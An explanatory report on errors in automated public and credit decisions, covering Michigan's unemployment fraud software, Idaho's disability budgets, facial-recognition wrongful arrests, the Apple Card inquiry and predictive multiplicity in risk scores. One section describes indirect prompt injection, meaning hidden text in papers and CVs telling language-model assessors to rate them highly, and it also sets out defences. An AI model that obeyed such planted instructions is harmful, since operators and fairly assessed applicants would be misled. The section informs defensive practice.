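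The rules treated a failure to respond as evidence of fraud, but people fail to respond for many reasons. Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and the agency sent its questionnaires and findings to her old address. It then took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she had reported the wrong income and should have kept her address current, but said it was a mistake. She later signed a court settlement admitting fraud. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped drawing benefits in June 2013, and in May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails.

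The wage figures could also be wrong. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged the pay much as Robodebt's officials did. Its progress report on cases that had involved some staff work, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to this averaging. In another 7.5 per cent, the agency had received the relevant information only after making its decision.

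Some information may have gone missing inside the system. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press article in Government Technology, describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, which often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed.

The 93 per cent in that title comes from a review of the agency's cases, although writers sometimes credit it to an audit. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the review overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 computer-made findings it covered. The state's Auditor General had published a separate audit in February 2016. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* reports that this audit found that only 8 per cent of appeals against computer-made findings upheld the fraud finding. Appeals are a poor guide to the other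 cases because people with good grounds are more likely to appeal.

The fullest count covers people who did not appeal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that staff re-examined 40,195 findings made by the computer and reversed 85 per cent. They also reversed 44 per cent of the 22,589 cases they re-examined that the computer began and an investigator then handled. The investigators may have improved the decisions or received stronger cases. They could also apply the same rules as the software, including the rule about silence.

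The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The fraud findings were wrong under the governing rule, but many of the overpayments were real, so the 93 per cent is not the share of people who owed nothing.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million. On 29 January 2024 a state court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared in it. Cahoo, Mendyk and two others sued two agency supervisors in federal court, but the appeal ruling, published as FindLaw's *Cahoo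 v. SAS Institute, Inc*, held the supervisors immune because no earlier case had clearly established that such questionnaires and notices were unlawful. The judges did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unlawful.

### Idaho's disability budgets

False records can also harm people they do not describe. Idaho pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution, and it uses software to set each person's yearly budget. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), an assessor records the person's needs, and the software starts with a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

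The state had built the tool from other participants' 2009 and 2010 records, so errors in those records could change this woman's budget even if every answer on her own form was right.

The state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a single person a budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733 of them, and nobody found out why at the time. A later analysis showed that crucial assessment data were missing. The court said 66 per cent of the records went unused, but the correct figure is 79 per cent, since only 733 of the 3,512 were used.

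The state argued that the remaining sample was still statistically significant. A large enough sample limits the effect of chance, but it doesn't help if the lost records differ from the ones that survived. The state's own analyst had found that the region around Caldwell was substantially under-represented, which he put down to a change in how its records were kept.

The judge, Lynn Winmill, concluded from the known errors that there were probably substantial unknown ones as well, and that the state lacked quality control. He did not have to recalculate anyone's budget to reach these conclusions, and other evidence supported them. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little, but nobody had checked the actual figure. Until the state abolished a stage at which staff could reconsider a budget, 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered went up.

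Errors could enter a new case too, because assessors copied scores by hand from many pages of a booklet to three worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He ordered the state to work with the participants' lawyers to improve the tool and test it regularly. Courthouse News reported that, under a settlement that October, the state agreed to design a new tool with an outside consultant and to leave existing budgets in place in the meantime.

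### Poor photographs and wrongful arrests

Facial recognition is another kind of matching, with a photograph in place of a name. The software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for faces in a database, and returns the closest matches. A blurred, dark or sideways picture contains less information, so its numbers may be close to those of many people. If the culprit is not in the database, the top result is the innocent person who looks most like the picture, and a larger database will usually contain a closer lookalike.

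In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018, and held him for about 30 hours. The Michigan State Police had run a poor still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of him. A detective put that photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who chose Williams although she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft.

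The line-up added little evidence, though it seemed to confirm the search. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing him with the same video. Any close lookalike would have had a good chance of being picked both times.

Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial-recognition result alone, and they need independent evidence before a line-up can include the person the software identified. The city also agreed to review the cases since 2017 in which officers had used the technology to get an arrest warrant.

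Other police forces kept making the same mistake. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found that 15 American police departments had arrested people identified by facial recognition without other evidence connecting them to the crime. That April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) over an indecent exposure two months earlier, after the software suggested him and the victim picked him out of a set of photographs. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location put him miles away. He spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

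Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve. According to local reporting in March 2026, bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

In January 2026 British police mistakenly arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. One input to that mistake was his photograph. According to The Guardian, the police had it because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021.

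In these cases, some officers did little checking before making an arrest. Investigators could have looked at height, phone data and bank records first. The cases cannot be used to estimate how often the technology is wrong, because nobody publishes a full count of the searches or of the arrests that follow them. They also over-represent people who could prove where they had been.

### Checks an operator can run

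The easiest check is for missing and impossible values, such as a blank date of birth or a $24 million care budget. It misses false values that are plausible, such as an averaged weekly wage in Michigan that looked like any other weekly wage. An operator also has to decide what to do with records that fail the check. Discarding them can leave a region or a group of people under-represented, and treating a blank as an answer can lead to a finding of fraud against someone whose letter was lost.

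An operator can also compare what the program received with the source record, such as the employer's payslip. This catches fields that went missing or changed during conversion. It does not catch a mistake the employer made on the payslip, or a record that was copied correctly but belongs to someone else.

Most operators can check only a sample of their records. If an auditor checks 300 records at random and finds no errors, she still can't confidently rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million records. At that rate, about one in 20 such samples would contain no errors (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

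Provenance logs record where an entry came from, who changed it and when. They were useful in the Michigan litigation, where an agency witness attributed the fraud findings against Mendyk to a human examiner. The case history had the word "batch" beside each change of stage, which meant the step was automatic, and the changes happened within seconds of one another, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. But a log can't establish that the first entry was true, and it omits any step its designers did not think to record.

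For a machine-learning model, an operator can also test whether a new case resembles the training data. The test should check combinations of fields, not just each field separately, because an age of 19 and a work history of 15 years are each ordinary but impossible together. The operator can then send strange combinations to a person for review. Similarly, the operator can reject photographs that are too small, dark or blurred to search with.

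Such a test finds unusual cases, which may be accurate. Someone with a rare disability could face a delay every year because few people in the training data resemble her. If a stranger's ordinary record were filed under her name, it would pass. The test also depends on sound training data. If Idaho had compared new cases with its 733 usable records, some people from around Caldwell might have looked unusual only because the state had lost so many of their neighbours' files.

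The alert on Ramirez could have passed all these checks, because his name was present, plausible, correctly copied and ordinary. TransUnion needed another fact about him, and an operator can often get one by asking the person. In the Michigan progress report, 15 per cent of the reversals followed contact with the claimant that produced new information. Answers need checking too, since some people will lie, but people can't correct an error if they never receive the question.

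### Documents written to steer a language model

Text in an application can also manipulate a large language model used to assess it. The model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's documents together as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A document can therefore include a sentence addressed to the model, such as a request to rate the applicant highly, in lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. Every fact in the document may be true, so checking the facts won't reveal it.

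People already try this. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, some asking AI reviewers for positive reviews only. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, was detecting hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scanned with AI. These findings don't show how often the attempts succeed.

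ICML, a machine-learning conference, provided better evidence that hidden text can work when it used the technique to catch reviewers. The organisers of its 2026 meeting hid instructions in the papers they sent out, telling any language model to put particular phrases in its review. Some reviewers who had agreed not to use such models submitted reviews containing the phrases, without noticing that the hidden text had changed what the models wrote. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers.

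An operator can remove hidden instructions by extracting only the text that a person would see on the page, or detect them by comparing that text with what the model receives. Neither method catches visible instructions, which can look like ordinary persuasion. The operator can also run the file again without the suspicious passage and see whether the recommendation changes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate the problem, because current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Letting a model's reading of a submitted document settle a case is therefore risky unless a person also reads the document.

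### The European duties on input data

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for public benefits, credit and policing. Article 10 requires developers who train such systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires protection against outsiders who try to manipulate the system, including with specially crafted inputs.

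Operators have a narrower duty under Article 26. They must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that they control the data. Article 26 doesn't require each input to be accurate, but the EU's data-protection law, which already applies, does require this for personal data. Operators must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them.

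Under the Act, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can exempt the police from it, so it may not apply to the kind of search that led to Williams's arrest.

None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were mostly due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

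Even then, the Act will not cover every automated decision, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude programs that only follow rules written entirely by people. MiDAS's fraud rules and TransUnion's comparison of names would probably be excluded, although both caused harm by using false or incomplete inputs.

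## Different outcomes for apparently identical cases

Two neighbours, Ana and Beth, apply to the same lender in the same month. They earn the same salary, owe the same amount and have never missed a payment. The lender approves Beth and refuses Ana. Ana can see that the results don't match, even though she can't trace the records the lender used.

Their cases are apparently identical, meaning that they match on every relevant fact the observer can see. The different outcomes may have come from a relevant fact that neither woman knows about, such as an old default in Ana's name, or from an irrelevant one, such as the phone she used to apply. They may also have come from chance, for example if the lender randomly assigns borderline files to a strict or a lenient clerk, or if the program itself has a random element. The difference is justified only if it came from a relevant fact and the lender's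 record of that fact is accurate.

If Ana's and Beth's applications don't differ in any relevant way and the governing rule allows only one right answer, the lender has made at least one mistake. But the mistake could be Beth's approval, so proving the inconsistency doesn't prove that Ana should have had the loan.

Different outcomes for apparently identical cases are stronger evidence of a wrong decision when the observer can see more of the facts behind it. If a statute makes a benefit depend on five facts, and two claimants match on all five but get different outcomes, there are few innocent explanations. A lender may use hundreds of facts, and neighbours who match on three of them may differ on many others. A decision-maker can also use a legitimate fact inconsistently. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a bank may treat income as decisive, but that people would trust it less if it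 relied on income to different degrees in similar cases.

An identical result for two very different people can also be a sign of error, though usually a weaker one, because a system that only approves or refuses must give the same answer to many people who have little in common. The same result is suspicious when the rule requires the decision-maker to distinguish between those people. Michigan's unemployment software, for instance, made findings of fraud both against people who had lied and against people who had made a mistake.

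A single result can be strange enough to raise suspicion without any comparison. In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), a case before a New York trial court, a teacher described a pupil who had answered 64 maths questions correctly and two incorrectly. The state's program gave the teacher 27 out of 100 for that pupil's progress because it had predicted an even better result, based on the pupil's top score the year before. The program measured progress rather than attainment, which partly explains the low score, but the score still suggests that the program handled top pupils badly. Large systems also produce some odd results when nothing is wrong. If a sound system produces a certain kind of result once in 100,000 cases, a million decisions will include about ten.

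### Measuring similarity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave a mathematical form to the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. For every pair of people x and y, a decision system M must satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of chances that the system gives person x of each possible outcome, such as a 70 per cent chance of approval and a 30 per cent chance of refusal. D measures how much two people's chances differ. d measures how much the people themselves differ in ways that matter to this decision, from 0 for no difference up to 1. Under the condition, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people themselves do.

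One way to calculate D is to take the difference in probability for each outcome, add the differences and halve the total. If x has a 70 per cent chance of approval and y has 62 per cent, their chances of refusal are 30 and 38 per cent, so D = ½(0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. The system may treat them this differently only if d is at least 0.08.

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose d or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. They did not want to rely on the company that makes the decisions, though it would remain free to pursue its own aims within the limit. Two lenders using the same d could look for different customers, one for people with good credit and the other for people with poor credit.

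They also admitted that obtaining such a measure is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. A regulator would have to decide, for example, whether two people with equal incomes but credit histories of three and ten years are 0.01 or 0.2 apart. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who are similar for one purpose may not be similar for another, so the regulator would have to repeat the work for each kind of decision. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter instead, but the arbiter would face the same difficulty.

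Checking the condition is also hard. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) uses a looser version that tolerates a small excess over d, and points out that examining a sample can't guarantee even this for every pair. The condition also concerns chances, so Ana and Beth could have had equal chances and still received different answers. Someone who sees only one answer for each can't tell whether the lender broke the condition.

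### Two applicants at the cut-off

Suppose the lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 0.5 and refuses everyone else. Ana scores 0.499 and Beth scores 0.501. If d is the difference between their scores, then d is 0.002. But Ana's chance of approval is 0 and Beth's is 1, so D is 1, which is 500 times the limit.

Moving the cut-off to 0.6 would give Ana and Beth the same answer, but it would give different answers to applicants who score 0.599 and 0.601. Under any hard cut-off, D is 0 for two people on the same side and 1 for two people on opposite sides, so the condition fails whenever two similar people fall on opposite sides.

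The lender could satisfy the condition with a lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to her score. Ana would have a 49.9 per cent chance and Beth 50.1 per cent, a difference of exactly 0.002. The lottery would also refuse one in ten of the applicants who score 0.9, which few lenders would accept. A more lenient regulator could set d at ten times the difference in scores, up to a maximum of 1. The lender could then confine the lottery to scores between 0.45 and 0.55, approving everyone above that range and refusing everyone below it.

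Most operators use a hard cut-off with no lottery, so different outcomes for two people who score close to it are weak evidence of a fault. A system working as designed produces such results, even though Ana might well have repaid. If she had scored 0.3 and Beth 0.7, the lender would have much more to explain. Anyone who finds two matching cases with different results should ask for both scores and the cut-off before drawing a conclusion.

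### Comparing two files

An investigator with access to the system can find out why the two women got different decisions. She first decides which facts make two cases alike, based on the governing rule, not the results. Then she looks for every applicant who matches Ana, including those the lender refused. If she compared Ana only with Beth, she might miss that the lender had refused 40 of the 42 people who matched Ana, which would make Beth's approval the unusual decision.

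She next checks that the same version of the program, with the same cut-off and rules, processed both files. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that people can get different decisions only because they were processed at different times. A change in the law between the two dates would justify the difference, while an update by the vendor would explain it but might not justify it.

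Suppose the version was the same, and the files differ in three entries that neither woman had thought to mention. The investigator replaces Ana's entries with Beth's, one at a time, restoring the original each time:

- Ana's file as submitted: refused
- with Beth's time at her current address: refused
- with Beth's type of phone: refused
- with Beth's number of credit cards: approved

Before she concludes that the number of credit cards changed the result, she runs Ana's unchanged file another 20 times. If the lender's system sometimes approves it, the approval in the last test may have been due to chance, and she will have to run each version of the file many times and compare the approval rates. If the system refuses it every time, the number of cards was enough to change the decision.

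She still has to decide whether it should have been. If experience with several cards reliably predicts repayment, the lender has a relevant reason. She should also look at how far each change moved the score. If Ana scored 0.499, almost any small improvement would have been enough, and the credit cards may deserve no special attention. Changing one entry at a time misses combined effects and can also produce a file that no real person would have, such as one with five credit cards but only one card's worth of credit.

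### Paired testing

Someone without access to the system can try paired testing, in which two testers approach the same decision-maker with matching circumstances and differ in only one characteristic, such as race. The US housing department used this method in a study published in 2013, with more than 8,000 tests in 28 metropolitan areas. When testers posed as home-buyers, estate agents mentioned roughly 17 per cent fewer homes to Black testers than to matched white testers.

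A single pair of tests proves little, because a flat may have been taken that morning or the agent may have been in a hurry. The study was strong because it ran many tests, and over many tests such accidents should affect both groups about equally. Human testers also never behave exactly alike. This problem doesn't arise with software that reads only a form, because a tester can submit two copies that differ in only one entry.

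Lending is harder to test from outside. A lender looks up each applicant's credit record, and an invented person doesn't have one. False statements on a loan application can also be a crime. And if the form doesn't ask about sex, a tester can't change that answer. She could change the first name, job history and shopping habits to ones more typical of the other sex, but she couldn't be sure which change mattered.

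Ana can do even less, since privacy rules usually keep her from seeing anyone else's file. She knows about Beth only because they talked. People tend to talk about results that surprise them, so the inconsistencies that reach the public are not a representative sample. Married couples can compare cases more easily than most people because they often know each other's finances well.

### The Apple Card

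Apple launched a credit card in August 2019 with the bank Goldman Sachs, which decided who got one and on what terms. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur, David Heinemeier Hansson, began complaining on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, which he blamed on sex discrimination. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during marriage. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. The bank also made new cardholders wait six months before they could get a higher limit.

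Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, PaymentsJournal reported. Within days the bank reviewed both couples' files, raised the wives' limits to match their husbands', and dropped the six-month wait.

From outside, this looked like strong evidence, because the spouses seemed to match on everything that mattered, the gaps were far too large to be explained by one spouse narrowly missing a cut-off, and the bank had backed down. The state's financial regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services, investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers. They used regression, a statistical method that can compare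 the results of men and women whose other recorded characteristics are the same.

The regulator found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or the unintended effect of a neutral policy. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The regulator also asked the bank to explain its decisions about each person who had complained to the department, and the bank did so in every case, citing facts such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

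Couples who shared their finances often had quite different credit records. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a long record of managing varied debts as a sign of future reliability, and someone who has always used a card on her husband's account may have a thinner record even if the household always pays its bills on time. The law did not entitle spouses to equal terms. The differences between them were real and lawful to consider, but the couples had not thought to compare their credit files.

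The regulator did criticise how the bank and Apple had treated their customers. The bank could explain its decisions to the regulator, but it had left customers confused. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a limit, so a woman approved for a tiny limit was entitled to less explanation than one the bank had turned down. The regulator thought the six-month wait had made matters worse. It also found that the bank, under pressure to launch by a particular date, seemed unprepared for results that would surprise people. Apple's website later described the data behind the bank's decisions, and in June 2020 the companies began a programme that tells some refused applicants how to qualify. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report.

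The investigation is good evidence against the charge of discrimination, but outsiders can't check the statistics because the regulator didn't publish the underlying figures. The report also doesn't explain why the bank raised the two women's limits. The bank may have found that they deserved higher limits, or it may have wanted to stop the bad publicity.

Lawful credit scoring can still perpetuate past discrimination. For example, if banks and families used to put mortgages in the husband's name, a method that gives higher scores to people with mortgages will favour husbands. The department acknowledged that lawful scoring can have this effect, and its head, Linda Lacewell, said that disparities in access to credit continued nearly 50 years after Congress banned discrimination in lending, according to Crowdfund Insider (2021).

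### Unexplained inconsistency in court

Courts can require a public agency itself to justify this kind of difference, and American judges treat an unexplained one as a sign that the agency acted arbitrarily. In the D.C. Circuit case *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023), the commission had let stock exchanges list two funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date. It then refused to let an exchange list Grayscale's fund, which held bitcoin itself.

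The court asked whether the funds were alike on the factors that mattered under the regulations and, if so, whether the Commission had adequately explained the different results. The prices of bitcoin and bitcoin futures were 99.9 per cent correlated, and the exchanges had identical arrangements for detecting fraud. The Commission said the difference in what the funds held was significant, but never showed why it would make fraud harder to detect. The judges cancelled the refusal, quoting an earlier ruling that called different treatment of "evidently identical cases" the essence of arbitrariness. They didn't order the Commission to approve the fund, but it approved Grayscale's and several others in January 2024.

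The same reasoning applies when an agency departs from its own past practice. The U.S. labour department had long accepted that car dealers need not pay overtime to staff who advise customers on repairs, then reversed itself with almost no explanation. In *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court said that an "unexplained inconsistency" in policy is a reason to find the change arbitrary. Under a similar New York rule for individual cases, restated in *Matter of Kopyt v Governor's Off. of Empl. Relations*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it neither follows its own precedent nor explains why it reached a different result on essentially the same facts. In *Matter of La Casa Di Arturo Inc. v New York City*, judges used that rule to overturn a decision against a business that had put tables and chairs on the pavement.

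English law is more cautious. The leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), arose from an investigation into tobacco price-fixing. Several companies admitted wrongdoing in return for lower penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked officials whether it would benefit if others appealed and won, and they assured it that it would. Six other companies then appealed successfully, and the authority repaid TM Retail. Gallaher and another company had settled on similar terms without asking for such an assurance, and they wanted their money back too.

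They lost, and the judges held that English administrative law has no separate principle of equal treatment. Consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule, and inconsistency matters because it may show that a decision was irrational. The authority had a reason for the difference, since TM Retail had relied on the assurance and the others had knowingly taken a risk. Lord Sumption added that the assurance had been a mistake, which the authority did not have to repeat for everyone. An agency whose software wrongly approves one claimant can therefore argue that it need not approve the next.

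Public Law for Everyone's *Consistency as a free-standing principle of administrative law?* (2018) criticises the ruling. An agency must still justify departing from its usual practice, but the article argues that the test, "rationality", is so vague that judges may fall back on instinct. It argues for a separate rule on consistency, with settled answers to questions such as when a practice is clear enough to count. The judges worried that they would have to decide which reasons for unequal treatment are good enough, which may be a question for politicians. The article argues that this isn't always hard, and that the judges had just done it for TM Retail.

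A court applied this idea to an algorithm in the case of Sheri Lederman, the teacher whose pupil had answered 64 questions correctly. New York's program scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with those of similar pupils across the state. Lederman scored 14 out of 20 ("Effective") in 2012–13 and 1 ("Ineffective") a year later, although her pupils' results were statistically similar. More than 60 per cent of them met the state's standards in English and more than 70 per cent in maths, against a state average of 31 per cent.

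The state's expert replied that 26 of her 32 pupils had done less well than similar pupils elsewhere. He also compared her with the 100 teachers whose pupils had the most similar earlier results, only three of whom had been rated ineffective. The judge, Roger McDonough, found that this comparison lacked the detail he needed to assess it, and that the state had not explained the fall from 14 to 1. He set aside her score as arbitrary, giving the unexplained swing as one of five reasons. The next year she was rated effective again. Her experts argued that the measure swings by chance with small classes, which would fit this pattern, though one bad year would fit it too.

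### The same wrong rule for everyone

Consistency is easier to check than correctness, but it isn't a substitute for correctness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. The coach applies the rule evenly, but it doesn't make the team any faster. Robodebt's averaging was also consistent, but it was unlawful.

Dwork and colleagues' condition has the same gap, because it only limits how differently a system may treat people. A system that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies it, even if some people plainly deserve a different result. An operator can also remove an inconsistency by making someone else worse off. In *The cornerstone of our law*, Foran (2022) describes this as the levelling-down objection to equal treatment. If Ana complains that Beth got a loan and she didn't, the lender could restore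 consistency by refusing Beth.

McDonough found Lederman's most telling point to be that the program always rated 7 per cent of teachers ineffective, even if pupils' results rose across the state. Comparing two teachers from the same year could not have exposed that fault, because the state applied the same quota to every teacher.

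## How a model comes to treat equal cases differently

Ana may have been refused and Beth approved because of an input that neither woman knew about, or because the program changed between the two decisions. Chance, either during the model's training or while the program runs, can also lead to different decisions for similar applicants. Checking for each of these four causes requires a different record or test.

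A stored copy of everything the program received would reveal an unseen input. Requesting the data again may not, because credit records change from month to month.

A log of the model version and cut-off used for each decision would show a change of program. If the lender kept the version that approved Beth, it could confirm the change by running Ana's stored file through that version. Updates can also affect one person assessed twice. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that a prisoner who has made progress may get no credit for it if a new model gives less weight to the facts that improved.

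A third cause is chance during training. A developer often picks at random which past borrowers the model learns from, and some models also start from random internal values. Once trained, an ordinary credit model gives identical files identical scores, so chance in training can't make it score Ana differently from someone with the same file. But it can determine whether one extra credit card moves her across the cut-off. The developer can't detect this from a log of decisions and has to retrain the model several times, with different random choices, to see whether Ana's result changes.

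Finally, the program may behave randomly when it runs. Running Ana's unchanged file several times can reveal this. An outsider can sometimes perform this test, unlike the others, by submitting the same form twice.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Retraining usually produces a model that is about as accurate as the original but gives some people different results. The existence of such competing models is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposes two ways to measure it. Both compare the model an operator plans to use with every model whose error rate is higher by at most a chosen amount.

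Ambiguity is the share of people whose result would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose results would change if the operator switched to a single competing model.

Discrepancy and ambiguity can differ widely. In an example adapted from Marx and colleagues, 100 applicants fall into four groups of 25. Each of four models is wrong about a different group and right about the other three, so all four are 75 per cent accurate. Any two models disagree about the two groups that one or the other gets wrong, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. Every applicant is in a group that one model gets wrong and the other three get right, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

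Accuracy limits discrepancy because, when there are only two possible results, two models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong. If the lender's model is wrong about 10 per cent of people and a competitor is wrong about 11 per cent, they can disagree about at most 21 per cent. Ambiguity can be higher, since different competitors can change the results of different people.

Marx and colleagues measured discrepancy and ambiguity on American criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained their own simple models on the data and did not test COMPAS itself. Among models at most 1 per cent less accurate than the best one, discrepancy was over 17 per cent and ambiguity was 44 per cent.

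These figures are for yes-or-no predictions. For risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts the people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount, such as ten percentage points.

Ambiguity treats someone whom one model in a thousand would refuse the same as someone whom half of them would refuse. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, therefore used a measure for each individual, called self-consistency, which is the chance that two models from the same training process agree about that person. If an operator trains B models, and B₀ of them refuse her while B₁ approve her, the estimate is

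1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Suppose the lender trains ten models, of which seven approve Ana and three refuse her. Ten models form 45 pairs. Each of the three refusing models disagrees with all seven approving ones, so 21 pairs disagree and 24 agree. Her self-consistency is therefore 24/45, or about 0.53, which matches the formula (1 − 42/90). Even with a seven-to-three majority in her favour, two models chosen at random are only slightly more likely to agree than to disagree. If nine approved and one refused, her self-consistency would be 0.8. For a large number of models, the lowest possible value is about 0.5, when they split evenly.

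Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy. A person whom all ten models wrongly refuse has a perfect score of 1.

Cooper and colleagues studied how predictions would change if the developer had collected slightly different records. To simulate this, they made 101 new training sets by drawing records at random from the training data, with repeats allowed, and trained a model on each. With random forests trained on the COMPAS records, about half of the people tested had a self-consistency (the probability that two of the models make the same prediction for a person) below 0.7, and for nearly a quarter it was about 0.5. If a court used just one of these models, its prediction for a person in that last group would depend mostly on which records the developer happened to collect.

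The models in such a set can also differ in how they treat groups. Cooper and colleagues found that individual models had very different error rates for the same group, and that most of the gaps between groups shrank when they looked at many models together. An auditor who tests one model for bias may therefore be partly measuring chance. This matters less to the people judged by that model, because its errors affect them whatever the average across models would have been.

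### Risk scores for prisoners in Catalonia

Singh and Castillo found much milder disagreement when they studied RisCanvi, a system that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. It uses 43 facts about each prisoner, including fixed ones, such as age at first offence, and ones that can change, such as education. Staff consider the resulting risk level in evaluations that can affect parole.

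The researchers used records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. With experts from Catalonia's justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program that determined whether each person had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They trained new models on the earlier releases and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

Each new model added up whole-number points and, by design, signs of rehabilitation could not raise a prisoner's score. Ten computer searches, each starting from a different model, looked for others with error rates within about one percentage point of the starting model's and with errors spread as evenly as possible across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The searches produced 78 models in total.

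Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a randomly chosen person 91 per cent of the time, and nearly 70 per cent of people got the same prediction from every model. The predictions matched this often even though the models assigned quite different points to the same facts. They differed mostly for people close to the cut-off.

Agreement could have been far lower. Singh and Castillo derived a formula for the worst case, in which the models spread their errors as evenly as possible across people. If 78 models are each wrong about 35 per cent of people, average self-consistency could be as low as 54 per cent. In Catalonia the models tended to be wrong about the same people, so they disagreed less. The researchers suggest that their requirements on rehabilitation and group errors may have increased agreement, because these ruled out many models that earlier studies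 would have counted.

Even so, more than 500 of the 1,881 people got a prediction that depended on the choice of model. That may be an undercount, because the searches didn't find every model that met the conditions. The 44 per cent figure for the COMPAS records came from a method designed to find any competing model that would change a person's result, so the two studies don't show that RisCanvi's data are less prone to disagreement. The researchers also say their results may not hold elsewhere or for other kinds of model.

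They proposed resolving disagreements by giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 models, much as a criminal court gives a defendant the benefit of the doubt. In the 2019 test, this method wrongly predicted reoffending for 28 per cent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43 per cent for the models the searches started from. It missed 31 per cent of those who did return, compared with 17 per cent for the starting models and 84 per cent for RisCanvi itself.

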